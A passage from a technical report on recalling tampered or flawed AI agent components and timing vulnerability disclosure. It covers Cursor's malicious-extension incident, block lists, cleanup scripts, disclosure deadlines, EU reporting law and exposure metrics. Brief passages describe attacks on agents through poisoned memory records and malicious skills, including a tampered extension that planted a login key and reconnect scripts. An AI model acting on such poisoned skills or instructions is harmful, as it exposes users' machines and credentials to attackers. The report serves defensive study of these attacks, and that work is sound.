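Firefox's milder option, a warning that users can override, suits accidental flaws. A user may need the flawed component for work, and an attacker may have no way to reach it, so a warning is fairer than a ban. There is seldom a good reason to let users keep a malicious component.

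Cursor delisted the tampered extension, blocked further distribution and then closed the whole extension marketplace while it checked the other extensions. It notified users and team administrators in the app and by email, but does not list a forced uninstall among its measures. It also persuaded the company hosting the attacker's server to take it offline. This cut the attacker's connection to every affected machine at once, including those whose owners never saw a notice, but left the attacker's code on them.

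A block list that used the extension's identifier would have disabled the real Claude Code extension for everybody. Blocking the two version numbers would also have blocked some clean copies, but users could have replaced those. Blocking by hash would have been the most precise, but on the first day Cursor's list had only one of the four correct hashes. Blocking the version numbers first and narrowing to hashes later would probably have done the least harm.

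Organisations can set up their own way to recall components. If every agent gets its skills and server settings from one managed source, an administrator can withdraw a component from all of them in one change. This doesn't cover copies that employees installed themselves, and a laptop that is switched off will get the change only when it next connects. If the agent on that laptop starts its components before it checks for changes, the withdrawn component will run once more.

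A company can recall a hosted component by blocking the server's address on its network and cancelling the server's access to connected accounts. Cancelling access is more reliable, because the server can use an old grant from anywhere, without going through an employee's machine.

### Cleaning up and confirming removal

Uninstalling the tampered extension did not undo its changes to the machine. It had added the attacker's key to the list of keys that could log in, and installed separate scripts that tried to reconnect about once a minute. On Macs, one script's name made it look like part of Apple's software. Cursor warned that the scripts would keep running after an uninstall and told users to consider rebuilding affected machines.

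Recalling a component from an agent means checking places that an ordinary program doesn't have, such as the agent's saved instructions, its memory and the settings that tell it which servers to start. In *SkillJack* (2026), Ying, Wu and colleagues ran attacks through skills that an agent had derived from poisoned records, and 80% of those attacks still worked after they deleted the records.

Replacing credentials is quickest when the services that issued them help. In the wider breach behind the extension attack, some of the stolen data contained customers' keys. Cursor emailed team administrators a list of the keys to replace and asked the issuing services to revoke them. Revocation by the issuer protects even customers who ignore the email. Cursor could not provide such a list for the extension itself, because an attacker who used the backdoor might have read any credential on the machine.

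Confirming removal means checking for every known trace, not just the component. Cursor offered a one-line check that reported a machine as unaffected if it didn't find the attacker's login key. But a machine could pass with the scripts still on it if the extension had failed to add the key or the owner had since replaced the key file. The longer cleanup scripts provide better evidence because they return an error if anything remains. A company can collect their results to see which machines don't yet have a successful one.

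The machines a recall misses often matter more than how quickly it reaches the rest. Suppose a recall reaches 900 of 1,000 installations after one day and the other 100 keep the component for 90 days. The total is 9,900 install-days, of which the missed machines account for 9,000. Reaching the 900 in half a day would cut the total by 450 install-days, while reaching half of the missed 100 on the first day would cut it by 4,450.

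### Wrongful recalls and abuse

A recall can remove a harmless component by mistake. In February 2025 Microsoft removed two visual themes for Visual Studio Code, with nearly nine million installs between them, after reports of suspicious code, and the editor uninstalled them from users' machines. Microsoft later decided that the themes were not malicious, apologised and restored the publisher's account. Those users lost only a colour scheme, but the same mistake with a component that runs a company's agents could stop the company's work.

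How sure a platform should be depends on the two possible costs. Let *h* be the harm from leaving a malicious component running for a day and *f* the harm from disabling a legitimate one for a day. Disabling does less expected harm when the probability *q* that the component is malicious satisfies

q > f / (h + f)

If a day with malware is 50 times as bad as a day without a useful tool, the threshold is about 2%. The automated scan by Liu and colleagues would pass, since reviewers confirmed that 3.7% of the skills it flagged were malicious. But a platform that disabled every flagged skill would lose about 26 unconfirmed skills for every confirmed one. The formula doesn't account for users who keep losing working tools and find a way to turn the recalls off.

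A quick human review is therefore usually worth the delay. With 1,000 installations, an hour's review adds about 42 install-days of exposure. Disabling a component before deleting it also helps, because an agent can restart it with its settings intact once somebody has corrected a mistaken recall.

The power to disable software is also a target for attackers. An attacker who took over a block list could switch off security tools on every machine that uses it just before an attack. If the recall system can also run cleanup programs, taking it over gives the attacker control of the machines, which is worse than the harm most bad components cause. A safer system can send only a signed list of software to disable. Requiring two people to approve each entry would make abuse harder, and publishing every entry would make it easier to notice.

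Even voluntary cleanup requires a good deal of trust. Cursor's Windows script needed administrator rights, and Cursor released it while still dealing with an intruder, whose last known attempt came on 1 November. Nothing suggests that anyone tampered with the scripts, but an attacker who altered them would have gained administrator access, which the malicious extension lacked on most machines.

A competitor could falsely report a rival's server as malware without stealing any credentials. Legitimate security tools are easy to accuse because they resemble attack tools, and the MCP Registry's ban on hacking tools could lead to disputes over them.

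A developer whose MCP server has been removed can appeal by opening an issue on the registry's GitHub page, giving the server's name and explaining why it doesn't meet the criteria for removal. The Model Context Protocol policy sets no deadline for an answer. If the appeal succeeds, the correction has to pass through the same catalogues as the original notice, which takes another 24 hours on average and up to 48 if they check daily. A catalogue that erased the entry and stopped checking it won't restore it, which is a good reason for catalogues to hide deleted servers and keep checking their status.

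## Deciding whom to tell about a flaw, and when

A recall notice reaches attackers as well as users. This matters little for a malicious component, because its author already knows what it does. But most attackers may first learn of an accidental flaw from the notice. People who find such flaws therefore usually report them privately first and publish them after a fix or an agreed deadline, a practice called coordinated disclosure.

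### When a day of secrecy helps

Some people favor waiting because publishing a flaw could help attackers exploit it before users can update. Others argue for publishing quickly, since users cannot protect themselves from a flaw they do not know about, and attackers may already know of it.

Suppose a flaw has no fix yet but will get one. Let *q* be the chance that attackers already know of it, and *a* the harm they do each day in secret if they do. Let *b* be the daily harm after publication if no user reacts, and *w* the share of that harm that users can prevent by acting on the warning, for example by switching the component off. Another day of secrecy does less harm than publication when

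qa < (1 − w)b

If *q* is 2%, *b* is ten times *a* and the warning prevents half the harm, the expected harm is 5*a* a day with publication and 0.02*a* with secrecy, so secrecy is far better. Proof that attackers are using the flaw raises *q* to 1. Even then, secrecy is better in this example unless the warning prevents more than 90% of the harm. With a malicious component, *q* is 1 and the attacker learns nothing from publication, so *b* equals *a* and publishing is better if the warning prevents any harm.

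A finder can often lower *b* without lowering *w* much, by telling users what to do while withholding how the attack works. GCVE's *Practical Guide to Vulnerability Handling and Disclosure* (2026) recommends something similar when attacks, a leak or the lack of a fix make an early warning necessary. The warning should give the known risk and the protective steps, and state what remains unresolved. (GCVE is a decentralised system for numbering vulnerabilities that works alongside CVE.)

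Early warnings should work better for agent components than for most software, because many companies could do without one skill for a week, while few could switch off their operating system for that long.

### How often attackers already know

The best-known evidence on secret attacks is Bilge and Dumitraş's 2012 study of 18 flaws, which drew on records from 11 million computers. According to Bonhomme and Dulaunoy's summary, the attacks lasted between 19 days and 30 months before disclosure and averaged 312 days. Nobody had previously known about the early attacks for 11 of the 18 flaws.

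Both sides can cite this study, because attacks increased by as much as 100,000 times after disclosure. If attacks on a flaw rose from one a day to ten, it would draw as many in about a month as it had in 312 days of secrecy. At 100,000 a day, that would take less than five minutes. Attack counts don't measure harm, though, since an attacker with a secret flaw may choose more valuable targets. The study also covers only flaws that attackers found before disclosure, so it can't show how often that happens.

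More recent data allow a rough estimate. VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026) counts 495 flaws with first evidence of exploitation in the first half of 2026, or 1.4% of the new CVE records. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) reports that for 23.43% of the exploited flaws, the evidence dates from the day of CVE publication or earlier. That is about 116 flaws, or one for every 300 new records. The true rate is higher because some attacks go unnoticed, but these data support a small *q* for a typical flaw.

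Attackers could also find the flaw during the wait. At the older estimate of 5.7% a year for rediscovery, there is a 0.7% chance that somebody else finds a given flaw within 45 days and a 1.4% chance within 90 days. If AI tools have made rediscovery ten times as fast, those chances rise to 7% and 13.5%. Even this faster rate would not by itself justify publishing most flaws immediately, because not every second finder is an attacker, but it would make a long wait harder to defend.

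### How quickly attacks follow disclosure

Published figures for the time from disclosure to attack range from a negative number to almost ten months, mainly because they measure different intervals. Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, measures from the patch. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) estimates that Mandiant's average fell to −7 days in 2025, meaning that attacks began on average a week before the patch. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* gives the earlier figures, and VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 2026* (2026) gives the shares for 2024 and 2025.

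| Source | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Kutscher, Help Net Security | Mean time from patch to first exploitation | 63 days in 2018, −1 in 2024, −7 in 2025 |
| VulnCheck | Share of newly exploited flaws with evidence of attack by the day of CVE publication | 23.6% in 2024, 29.0% in 2025, 23.4% in early 2026 |
| VulnCheck | Median time from CVE publication to VulnCheck's list of exploited flaws | 120 days in 2025, 80 in early 2026 |
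| Bonhomme and Dulaunoy | Median time from disclosure to first evidence of exploitation, where the evidence came later | 298 days |

A few very early attacks could pull the average down to −7 days even if attackers usually strike after the patch. For example, the average would be −7 if attackers exploited nine flaws five days after the patch and a tenth 115 days before it. The medians of 80 and 298 days may greatly overstate the time to the first attack, because an attack can come long before a flaw is listed. According to VulnCheck's method notes, its interval ends when it lists a flaw, and most of the dates behind the 298 days are also catalogue listings.

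All of these figures also leave out the large majority of flaws, which nobody is known to have attacked. For the few that attackers target, a finder should plan for attacks within days of publication, or before it. Rapid7 (2026) counted 146 newly disclosed serious flaws with confirmed exploitation in 2025, up from 71 a year earlier.

Users patch more slowly than that. Tenable (2026), citing Verizon's annual breach report, puts the median time to patch at 43 days, up from 32. The premise that publication helps attackers before users can update therefore holds for the flaws that attackers choose to exploit, even when a fix is ready on the day of publication. CISA now advises users to patch especially dangerous flaws within as little as three days, but this does not change the finder's deadline.

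### What current deadlines allow

CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates disclosures, generally publishes 45 days after its first attempt to contact a vendor. npm's embargo is also 45 days. CERT/CC's *Choosing a Disclosure Policy* describes 45 to 90 days as the normal range and recommends treating any deadline as the start of a negotiation. VulnCheck's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* allows 120 days with no extensions. Among smaller security firms, Tanto Security's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* adds time for users to update, and Securin varies the deadline by severity.

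| Finder or coordinator | Normal deadline |
|---|---|
| CERT/CC | 45 days, negotiable |
| npm | 45 days |
| Securin | 45 days for critical flaws, 90 for high or medium, 120 for low |
| Tanto Security | 90 days for a fix, then 30 for users to install it |
| Zero Day Initiative | 120 days |
| VulnCheck | 120 days, no extensions |

Several policies shorten the wait before disclosure when attackers are already using the flaw. Securin may cut it to seven days if there is no patch, or to 72 hours if working attack code becomes public.

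The two repair forecasts for the 53 reported MCP server flaws give a rough idea of how often each deadline would pass without a fix. One forecast has a constant repair rate, and in the other, 12 flaws are never repaired.

| Deadline | Share of flaws still open when it passes |
|---|---|
| 45 days | 46–50% |
| 90 days | 25–30% |
| 120 days | 15–26% |

Doubling the deadline from 45 to 90 days lets maintainers finish another 16% to 25% of the repairs. Another 30 days adds only 4% to 9%, so there is little reason to give the maintainer of a typical MCP server more than 90 days unless they are making progress. But the reports behind these figures were public from the start, and maintainers might work faster or slower under a private deadline.

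AI-driven discovery has not visibly changed the usual deadlines. The October 2026 edition of GCVE's guide still describes 60 or 90 days as the informal norm, and VulnCheck tracked 1,611 AI-found flaws against a 90-day deadline. VulnCheck reports a "growing patch gap", which is consistent with the low repair rates in other large batches of AI-generated reports.

Large numbers of reports strain maintainers. If a finder sends a project 60 valid reports on one day and the maintainer can fix two a week, about 26 flaws will be fixed when a 90-day deadline expires. The finder would then publish about 34 unfixed flaws at once. The finder could avoid this by sending the most serious reports first and starting each deadline when the maintainer can begin work, but the later flaws would stay secret for longer. GCVE asks people who run automated reporting systems to validate their findings, supply reproducible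 evidence and avoid duplicates.

Attackers do not yet seem unusually interested in the flaws that AI finds. VulnCheck found evidence that attackers had exploited 14 of 1,061 such flaws (1.3%), close to the 1.4% rate for all CVE records. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows*, VulnCheck's Patrick Garrity sees an advantage for defenders so far. Many of these flaws are recent, though, and attackers may still exploit more of them.

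### Four cases

The best order of notification depends on who can end the exposure.

| Case | Who hears first | What the finder holds back | What ends the wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaw with a responsive maintainer | The maintainer | The flaw and how to exploit it | A released fix, the deadline, a leak or attacks |
| Flaw in an abandoned component | The maintainer, then a coordinator | How to exploit the flaw | A short fixed period without an answer |
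| Malicious component | The registry and whoever hosts the files | Very little | Removal, or about a day without action |
| Flaw in a hosted service | The operator | The flaw and how to exploit it | A fix on the operator's servers, or the deadline |

#### A responsive maintainer

The finder should report the flaw to the project's private security contact and agree on a publication date. CERT/CC gives 24 to 48 hours as a common time for acknowledging a report. GCVE advises maintainers to accept a useful report even if it arrives through the wrong channel, since rejecting it only wastes time.

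A flaw largely stops being secret once its fix is public, even if the agreed disclosure date is later, because anyone can compare the old code with the new. For an open-source component, they can do this as soon as the maintainer uploads the change, sometimes weeks before a release. VulnCheck treats any published patch as public disclosure and issues its own advisory the same day. The best plan is to prepare the fix in private, then upload it, release it and publish the advisory together. The typical 19-day gap between an npm fix and its advisory gives attackers who read code changes a head start, while most users don't yet know the update is urgent.

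Technical details can be published later than the advisory. Securin withholds them for 30 to 45 days after a patch is released, roughly the median time that organisations take to install one. The delay probably slows less capable attackers, but it won't stop anyone who can work out the flaw from the patch.

Flaws in skills are harder to disclose because so many people keep their own copies. Someone who finds a flaw cannot privately warn hundreds of copy owners and expect it to stay secret. Linux distributors can prepare their updates together on a private mailing list, but its rules limit the secrecy to 14 days. A similarly short period would give the main skill marketplaces time to prepare. GCVE recommends that the advisory then warn everyone else that copies may need their own fix, and that nobody delay the advisory indefinitely while trying to find every copy.

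#### An abandoned component

Delaying publication of a flaw works for a maintained component because a fix arrives before attackers learn of the flaw. When no fix is coming, the delay only postpones the dangerous period after publication. For example, if users take an average of 30 days to remove a flawed skill once they hear about it, publishing today leaves them exposed for another 30 days, while publishing in 45 days leaves them exposed for 75. Attackers get 30 days after publication either way.

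A short wait is still useful, since the maintainer may be on holiday, or a coordinator may find somebody who maintains another copy of the software and can fix it. CyberDagger, a small security firm, publishes about 45 days after telling CERT/CC of a flaw in software that is abandoned or whose maintainer doesn't respond. Finders should avoid waiting twice. If a finder gives the maintainer 45 days before contacting a coordinator and then waits another 45, users stay uninformed for three months with no prospect of a fix.

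GCVE suggests that the people affected choose an acting coordinator, who keeps a timetable but gains no authority over the project. The advisory should state that no fix exists and name a replacement if there is one.

A maintainer who refuses to repair a flaw leaves users in much the same position. Under VulnCheck's policy, the agreed timeline may no longer apply after a refusal. Microsoft, for example, responded to the report about its MarkItDown server by saying that the behaviour was intended, so waiting longer would have gained users little.

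#### A malicious component

The finder should report to whoever can stop new installations. For a malicious MCP server, Model Context Protocol's *Frequently Asked Questions* asks people to report it first to the site that hosts the package, such as npm or PyPI, and then to open an issue on the MCP Registry's GitHub page with a title beginning "Abuse report". Anyone, including the attacker, can read issues on a public GitHub project, which is another reason to contact the package host first, but not a reason to wait long before opening the issue. Vercel and GitHub removed the cloned Paperclip skills within 12 hours of Zenity's report.

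If an attacker has hijacked an honest publisher's component, the publisher also needs to know immediately. The finder should contact it through a channel that the attacker is unlikely to control, such as the publisher's security address, instead of the account that released the bad version.

Withholding a malicious component's name, affected versions or removal steps has little benefit. The finder may need a few hours to save evidence and confirm that the component is malicious. If the registry does nothing within about a day, a public warning at least lets users remove the component themselves.

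#### A flaw in a hosted service

An operator's fix reaches every user at once, so users don't need an extra 30 days to update. The finder can publish as soon as the operator has confirmed the fix and the finder has checked it.

Users still need an advisory even when they have nothing to install. Attackers may have read their data or used their connected accounts before the repair, and only the operator can tell them when the flaw began and ended. GCVE recommends publishing an advisory even when a fix reaches users silently.

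Vulnerability records used to mainly cover software that people install, but they can now cover hosted services too. GCVE (2026) includes cloud services in its draft rules on what a record may describe, and CVE has a tag for flaws known to exist only in a hosted service, as adulau explains on a GCVE forum. The tag does not apply if people can also run the software themselves. This matters for MCP servers, because one developer may offer both a hosted version and a package. Publishing the flaw as soon as the hosted version is safe would expose everyone who runs the package, so the finder should wait until the package has a fix too.

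### What the law requires

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets a separate timetable for telling the authorities. Since 11 September 2026, a manufacturer has had to report a flaw in its product if attackers are actively exploiting it, as well as any severe incident that affects the product's security. GCVE's guide sets out the stages:

| Report | Exploited flaw | Severe incident |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Within 24 hours of becoming aware | Within 24 hours of becoming aware |
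| Fuller notification | Within 72 hours of becoming aware | Within 72 hours of becoming aware |
| Final report | Within 14 days of a fix or other protective measure | Within one month of the fuller notification |

An agreement to keep a flaw secret does not extend these deadlines. If a finder sends a manufacturer convincing evidence of attacks at 5 pm on a Friday, the early warning is probably due by 5 pm on Saturday. Finders can help by putting this evidence at the top of the report and saying when they observed it. A flaw that nobody has exploited does not trigger the reporting duty, however serious it is.

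The reports go to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and are not public. cyberresilienceact.eu's *A Newly Adopted Delegated Act Lets Authorities Hit Pause on Vulnerability Disclosure* (2026) points out that this creates a register of exploited and often unfixed flaws, which would be very valuable to an attacker. The delegated act, published by EUR-Lex, allows a national team that is mediating a coordinated disclosure to delay passing a report on to others, but only for as long as strictly necessary.

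The Act covers few volunteers because it applies to products supplied in the course of a commercial activity. A person who publishes a skill as a hobby and earns nothing from it is normally exempt. Free products are not automatically exempt, however, and a company that gives away an MCP server to attract customers to a paid service may well be covered. A manufacturer that builds a volunteer's component into its own product must report an exploited flaw in that component as a flaw in the product. Some organisations that support open-source projects, which the Act calls stewards, will have reporting duties from 11 December 2027.

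For most community skills, then, nobody has a legal duty to report a flaw, and the finder's own decision matters more than the Act.

US state laws on frontier AI, such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, also require incident reports, but only from developers of the most advanced models and only about serious safety incidents involving those models. A password-stealing skill would not normally count, even if one of those models was running it.

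### Which dates an advisory should give

An advisory has to let users work out whether they were exposed, for how long, and what to do. Suppose one lists versions 1.2 to 1.4 of a component as affected, 3 March as the start of attacks, and 20 March as the date version 1.5 fixed the flaw. A user who installed version 1.3 on 10 March and updated on 25 March should check those 15 days for signs of a break-in. A user who went straight from version 1.1 to 1.5 has nothing to check. Neither could have known this from an advisory that contained only an instruction to update.

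CERT/CC's template has places for the dates of the first attempt to contact the vendor, the vendor's response, the patch and the disclosure. People can read these dates easily, but programs often cannot tell which event a date belongs to. On 1 October 2026 GCVE announced a draft format, BCP-05-X-03, that gives each event a fixed type. The format covers discovery, reporting, acknowledgement, repair and publication, and according to GCVE's *Best Current Practice (BCP)* it can also record notifications to regulators.

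X-03 was a month old when Bonhomme and Dulaunoy found no dates for reports to vendors, so the missing dates are weak evidence of whether publishers will adopt the format. A second draft, BCP-05-X-04, followed on 17 November. It combines events from several publishers, keeps the source of each event, and can include intervals calculated from the events.

The exact event types matter. X-03 distinguishes a fix that a developer has written from one that users can install. One publisher recorded only the first, so the researchers' software classed the flaw as unpatched even though a fixed version was already out. An advisory for an agent component should include at least these dates:

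| Date | What it tells the reader |
|---|---|
| Release of the first affected version, or the day a hosted service became vulnerable | The earliest possible exposure |
| Discovery, report and acknowledgement | Where time passed before the repair |
| Release of the fix, or removal from the registry | When users could update, or when new installs should have stopped |
| First known attack | Which period to investigate |
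| Publication and latest revision | Whether the reader has the current advice |

The first row needs care because listing every old version as affected sends unaffected users looking for break-ins. GCVE advises publishers to say so when they don't know whether a version is affected.

A skill may not have a version number, because the format doesn't require one. In that case, the advisory should identify the skill by the registry's name and either a file hash or the exact state of the source repository.

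The removal steps need the same precision. For an accidental flaw, GCVE recommends explaining how to confirm that the fixed version is running and warning users if reverting to the old version would restore the flaw. For a malicious component, the steps must cover anything that survives an uninstall and any credentials it could have read. If the only protection is a workaround, the advisory should not call it a fix, because users may then stop watching for the actual fix.

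## Choosing which delay to cut and checking that it fell

Once an organisation knows the date of each stage in a flaw's history, it can work out which delay is easiest to cut. Suppose it has 1,000 installations of a component with an accidental flaw. Someone discovers the flaw 60 days after installation, and the maintainer releases a fix 5 days later. The organisation takes 3 days to notice the fix, and its users take another 20 to install it. Each installation is therefore exposed for 88 days, which adds up to 88,000 install-days across all 1,000.

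### Three ways to spend 300 hours

The organisation expects about one such flaw a year and can spend 300 staff hours a year on the problem. It has three options, with invented costs:

- A second scanner costs 300 hours, mostly for reviewing alerts. It catches one flaw in six on the day of installation, and the rest still take 60 days, so the average time to discovery falls to 50 days.
- A daily automatic comparison of installed versions with new advisories costs 60 hours. It cuts the average time to notice a fix from 3 days to half a day.
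- Automatic removal, which updates or disables the component without waiting for the user, costs 240 hours, including repairs when it breaks something. It reaches 90% of machines in 2 days and the others still take 20, for an average of 3.8 days.

| Change | Stage before | Stage after | Install-days saved | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second scanner | 60 days | 50 days | 10,000 | 300 hours |
| Daily advisory check | 3 days | 0.5 days | 2,500 | 60 hours |
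| Automatic removal | 20 days | 3.8 days | 16,200 | 240 hours |

The budget covers either the scanner or the other two changes together. Those two save 18,700 install-days, almost twice as many as the scanner, even though discovery takes up 60 of the 88 days. Spending on the longest stage is a poor choice if the budget can shorten it only a little.

Some of these inputs are guesses, so the organisation should check whether other plausible values would change its choice.

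| Input | Range tried | Scanner saves | Other two save | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Days the scanner takes off discovery | 0 to 30 | 0 to 30,000 | 18,700 | Scanner, if above 18.7 days |
| Current time to notice | 1 to 10 days | 10,000 | 16,700 to 25,700 | Other two |
| Current time to removal | 12 to 30 days | 10,000 | 11,500 to 27,700 | Other two |
| Machines that automatic removal reaches | 50% to 100% | 10,000 | 11,500 to 20,500 | Other two |

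The answer depends only on the scanner's effect on discovery, which is also the hardest input to estimate. In the npm tests by Guo and colleagues, adding a second tool caught almost nothing the first had missed in one pairing, and about half of it in another. Catching half would cut the average here by 30 days.

The 60-day figure is also uncertain, and probably too low, because it leaves out flaws that nobody has found. If discovery takes 120 days on average, a scanner that catches one flaw in six saves 20 days and becomes the slightly better choice.

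Before committing 300 hours, the organisation could run the second scanner on known flaws that its first scanner missed. If the discovery time is 60 days, the second scanner would need to catch more than about 31% of them.

### The same choice for a credential thief

If the component steals credentials the first time it runs, exposed installs matter more than install-days. None of the three changes spares many installations if all 1,000 receive the component on the first day, but the changes can help more if installations happen gradually. Suppose employees can keep installing an internal copy after the registry delists the original, and the installations are spread evenly over the 68 days until the organisation notices the problem. Each day cut from those 68 days avoids about 15 exposed installs.

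| Change | Install-days saved, accidental flaw | Exposed installs avoided, credential thief |
|---|---|---|
| Second scanner | 10,000 | 147 |
| Daily advisory check | 2,500 | 37 |
| Automatic removal | 16,200 | 0 |

Automatic removal drops from first place to last, and the scanner is now the better use of the 300 hours. The advisory check avoids slightly more exposed installs per hour of work, so an organisation with only 60 hours should start with it. Earlier notice also lets people revoke stolen keys sooner, a benefit the table doesn't include.

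Running the scanner before the first installation would raise its expected saving from 147 to 167. The scanner would then also work when everybody installs on the same day.

Each stage of delay can matter a lot in a real attack. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes an attack in which malicious versions of LiteLLM, a popular Python package for working with language models, stole credentials when installed. The first report came 1 hour 19 minutes after the upload, and PyPI quarantined the package 1 hour 12 minutes after that. People and automated systems downloaded the malicious versions more than 119,000 times, or about 780 times a minute.

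At that rate, halving the time to the first report would have avoided about 31,000 downloads, and halving the time from report to quarantine about 28,000. Pinning versions could have avoided more. PyPI estimates that 40% to 50% of LiteLLM installations were unpinned and fetching the latest version. Pinning half of those would have avoided about 60,000 malicious downloads.

Automating a step does not always make it faster. In a related attack on another package, telnyx, reports from trusted researchers triggered an automatic quarantine. This happened 1 hour 57 minutes after the first report, longer than it took to quarantine LiteLLM. The system may have been waiting for enough trusted reports.

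### When a better scanner makes the average worse

Suppose the organisation buys the second scanner and then checks whether discovery has become faster. In its first month, the scanner finds 50 flaws that are 20 days old and 100 that are 300 days old:

(50 × 20 + 100 × 300) / 150 = 207 days

The 100 old flaws were there all along, but the previous average of 60 days left them out because nobody had found them yet. Including them makes discovery look more than three times slower.

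Grouping flaws by the month of their introduction separates the backlog from new cases, but it makes discovery seem faster than it is for recent months. Suppose people find half of each month's flaws after 20 days and the other half after 300. By the end of December, they have found all of January's flaws, after an average of 160 days, but only the half of July's that took 20 days. Discovery therefore seems eight times faster for July's flaws, even though the delays are the same for both months.

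A fairer comparison gives every group the same amount of time. People found 50 of January's flaws and 50 of July's within 30 days of introduction. If the organisation installed 1,000 components in each month, both rates are 50 per 1,000. Dividing by the number of flaws found so far would bring the distortion back, giving 50% for January and 100% for July.

Even the fairer rate can rise when the scanner hasn't improved, because there are more flaws to find. The organisation can tell whether the scanner has improved by planting harmless test flaws, since it knows how many it planted and when it planted each one.

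### How many incidents it takes to see a change

Averages over a few incidents also vary a lot by chance. Surfing Complexity's *MTTR* (2024) simulates outages whose durations are all drawn from the same long-tailed distribution, with a mean of 15 minutes. (MTTR stands for "mean time to resolve" here, and often for "mean time to remediate" in security.) With 25 outages a month, the average started below 5 minutes, rose to about 12 in the third month, fell back below 5 by the eighth, and jumped in the twelfth. A manager could easily have credited someone with the drop after the third month, even though it happened by chance.

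*Incident Metrics in SRE*, a Google report by Davidovič, uses simulations and statistical analysis to argue that average recovery times are a poor way to judge whether a change worked. Both works are about outages, but exposure windows also have long tails, and most organisations have few serious component incidents to average.

Even without an extreme tail, the average window can vary widely by chance. If the four stages in the worked case vary independently and each follows an exponential distribution, the average over 25 incidents could fall anywhere between roughly 65 and 115 days.

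The daily advisory check shortens the total window by only 2.5 days, by cutting the time to notice from 3 days to half a day. To have an 80% chance of detecting that reduction in the total window, the organisation would need about 10,000 incidents before the change and 10,000 after it. If it measured only the time to notice, it would need about six before and six after.

It therefore makes sense to measure the stage the change was meant to shorten. An organisation with one serious flaw a year can collect cases faster by timing its response to every advisory, including minor ones. It should still check the total delay, in case staff hear about fixes sooner but take longer to apply them.

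### How a reported window can shrink by itself

The easiest way to improve a response-time figure is to change where it starts or ends. All of these figures describe the same worked case:

| Start | End | Reported time |
|---|---|---|
| Installation | Removal | 88 days |
| Installation | Fix or delisting | 65 days |
| Discovery | Removal | 28 days |
| Discovery | Fix or delisting | 5 days |

An organisation that reported a delay of 88 days last year and 28 this year may have changed only the point from which it starts counting. Counting the fix or delisting as the end leaves out 23,000 install-days during which every copy is still running.

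A closed ticket is also an unreliable end date. *Mean Time to Remediate Is Not a Fielding Model* (Omelchenko, 2026) points out that a team can close a ticket before the fix reaches the machines. The paper also warns against averaging emergency fixes with routine ones. If emergency fixes take 2 days and routine ones 40, raising the emergency share from 20% to 50% cuts the average from 32.4 days to 21 without making either kind faster.

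Two teams with the same average lag can also differ in how well they keep up with attackers. Omelchenko modelled how much pressure from adapting attackers a patching process could withstand, and kept the average lag at 30 days in every case. Compared with installing fixes continuously, installing them every two months lowered that limit by 17.4%, monthly by 5.2%, and every two weeks by 1.3%. The cases are invented, so the direction of the effect is more useful than the percentages.

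Leaving out cases that are still open also lowers the average. In an example from Cyentia, a security research firm, 750 closed vulnerabilities were open for an average of 70 days. Adding another 250 that are still open, counting their time so far, raises the average to 108 days. A team can therefore lower its reported average by fixing easy flaws and neglecting hard ones.

Empirical Security's *Remediation Half‑Life* recommends instead measuring how long it takes to fix half of the open flaws. Across more than 500 firms, it reports a half-life of 158.6 days and a mean of 182.8 days. That mean is low for that half-life. If firms fixed flaws at a constant rate, the mean would be about 229 days, and a long tail of slow fixes should raise it further. The reported mean probably leaves out many flaws that were still open.

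The half-life doesn't change if the slower half gets slower. Reporting the share still affected after 7, 30 and 90 days would show that slowdown.

Qualys' *The Broken Physics of Remediation* applies this kind of measure to more than a billion records from 10,000 organisations over four years. The share of vulnerabilities still open after 7 and 30 days rose while the number of critical ones grew 6.5-fold. With that much growth, a team can fix more flaws than ever and still leave a larger share open. Qualys sells vulnerability-management software, so it has a commercial interest in this finding.

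An average that counts every flaw equally can also miss most of the exposure. In the Maven data from Hasan and colleagues, the top 10% of flaws accounted for 72.1% of the pairings between a flaw and an exposed project. If an organisation takes 2 days to remove each of nine flaws with 10 installations and 88 days to remove one with 1,000 installations, the average is 10.6 days per flaw but 81 days per installation.

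Finally, response times can improve because fewer people report problems. If a registry handles 60 obvious cases in one day each and 40 difficult ones in ten days each, its average is 4.6 days. If people stop reporting the difficult cases, the average falls to one day, but the components involved stay available. ClawHub may already get little help from its users, since Xiong and Zhang found that 77.86% of its skills had neither a star nor a comment.

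### What registries publish

PyPI appears to publish more about its response times than agent registries do. According to PyPI (2025), it handled more than 2,000 malware reports in 2025, 66% of them within 4 hours and 92% within 24 hours. The slowest took four days. These times start when someone reports a package, so a package like fabrice, which went more than three years without being exposed, could still count as handled within 4 hours.

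PyPI's *Safety and Security Engineer Year in Review* (2024) gives a similar figure for the year from August 2023, with over 90% of issues resolved in under 24 hours. More than 95% of those took less than a minute of an administrator's time, so most of the delay was presumably waiting. Better coverage at night and at weekends might reduce that delay more than faster reviewing would.

Neither of the two main agent registries gives response times in its moderation rules. OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety* describes how ClawHub hides or holds suspicious listings, but it directs reports of vulnerabilities in a skill's own code to the publisher, so ClawHub's report counts would leave out most accidental flaws. The MCP Registry's *Moderation Policy* states that the registry may still list content it should have removed.

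The best figures for agent components come from outside researchers, and they cover only known cases. Registries removed all 157 malicious skills that Liu and colleagues found in their sweep, but *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026), which covers the same skills, calls 157 a lower bound. The sweep probably missed about 78 more. If those stayed listed, registries removed only about 67% of all the malicious skills.

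Outsiders may not be able to repeat such measurements. Xiong and Zhang lost access to ClawHub's public Git history and the text of its comments during their study. Santos-Grueiro had to reconstruct the removal times of malicious npm and PyPI releases from advisories and incident reports, because the registries no longer served the releases.

### What to record

An organisation that runs agents should keep these figures for each incident:

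- When the bad version arrived on each machine and when it stopped running, based on the machine's own records.
- When somebody discovered the problem, when a fix or delisting followed, and when the organisation noticed.
- How many installations ran the bad version, and which credentials it could reach.
- How many machines were still affected after 7, 30 and 90 days, with a separate count of machines that nobody could check.
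- Whether the fix went through the emergency or the routine process.

The organisation should also log how many components it scans and the date of any change to a scanner or a definition. Otherwise, nobody will be able to tell a real improvement from a new way of counting. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy note that only the organisation can supply the removal dates, because public records don't include them.

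A registry sees a different part of the window and should record:

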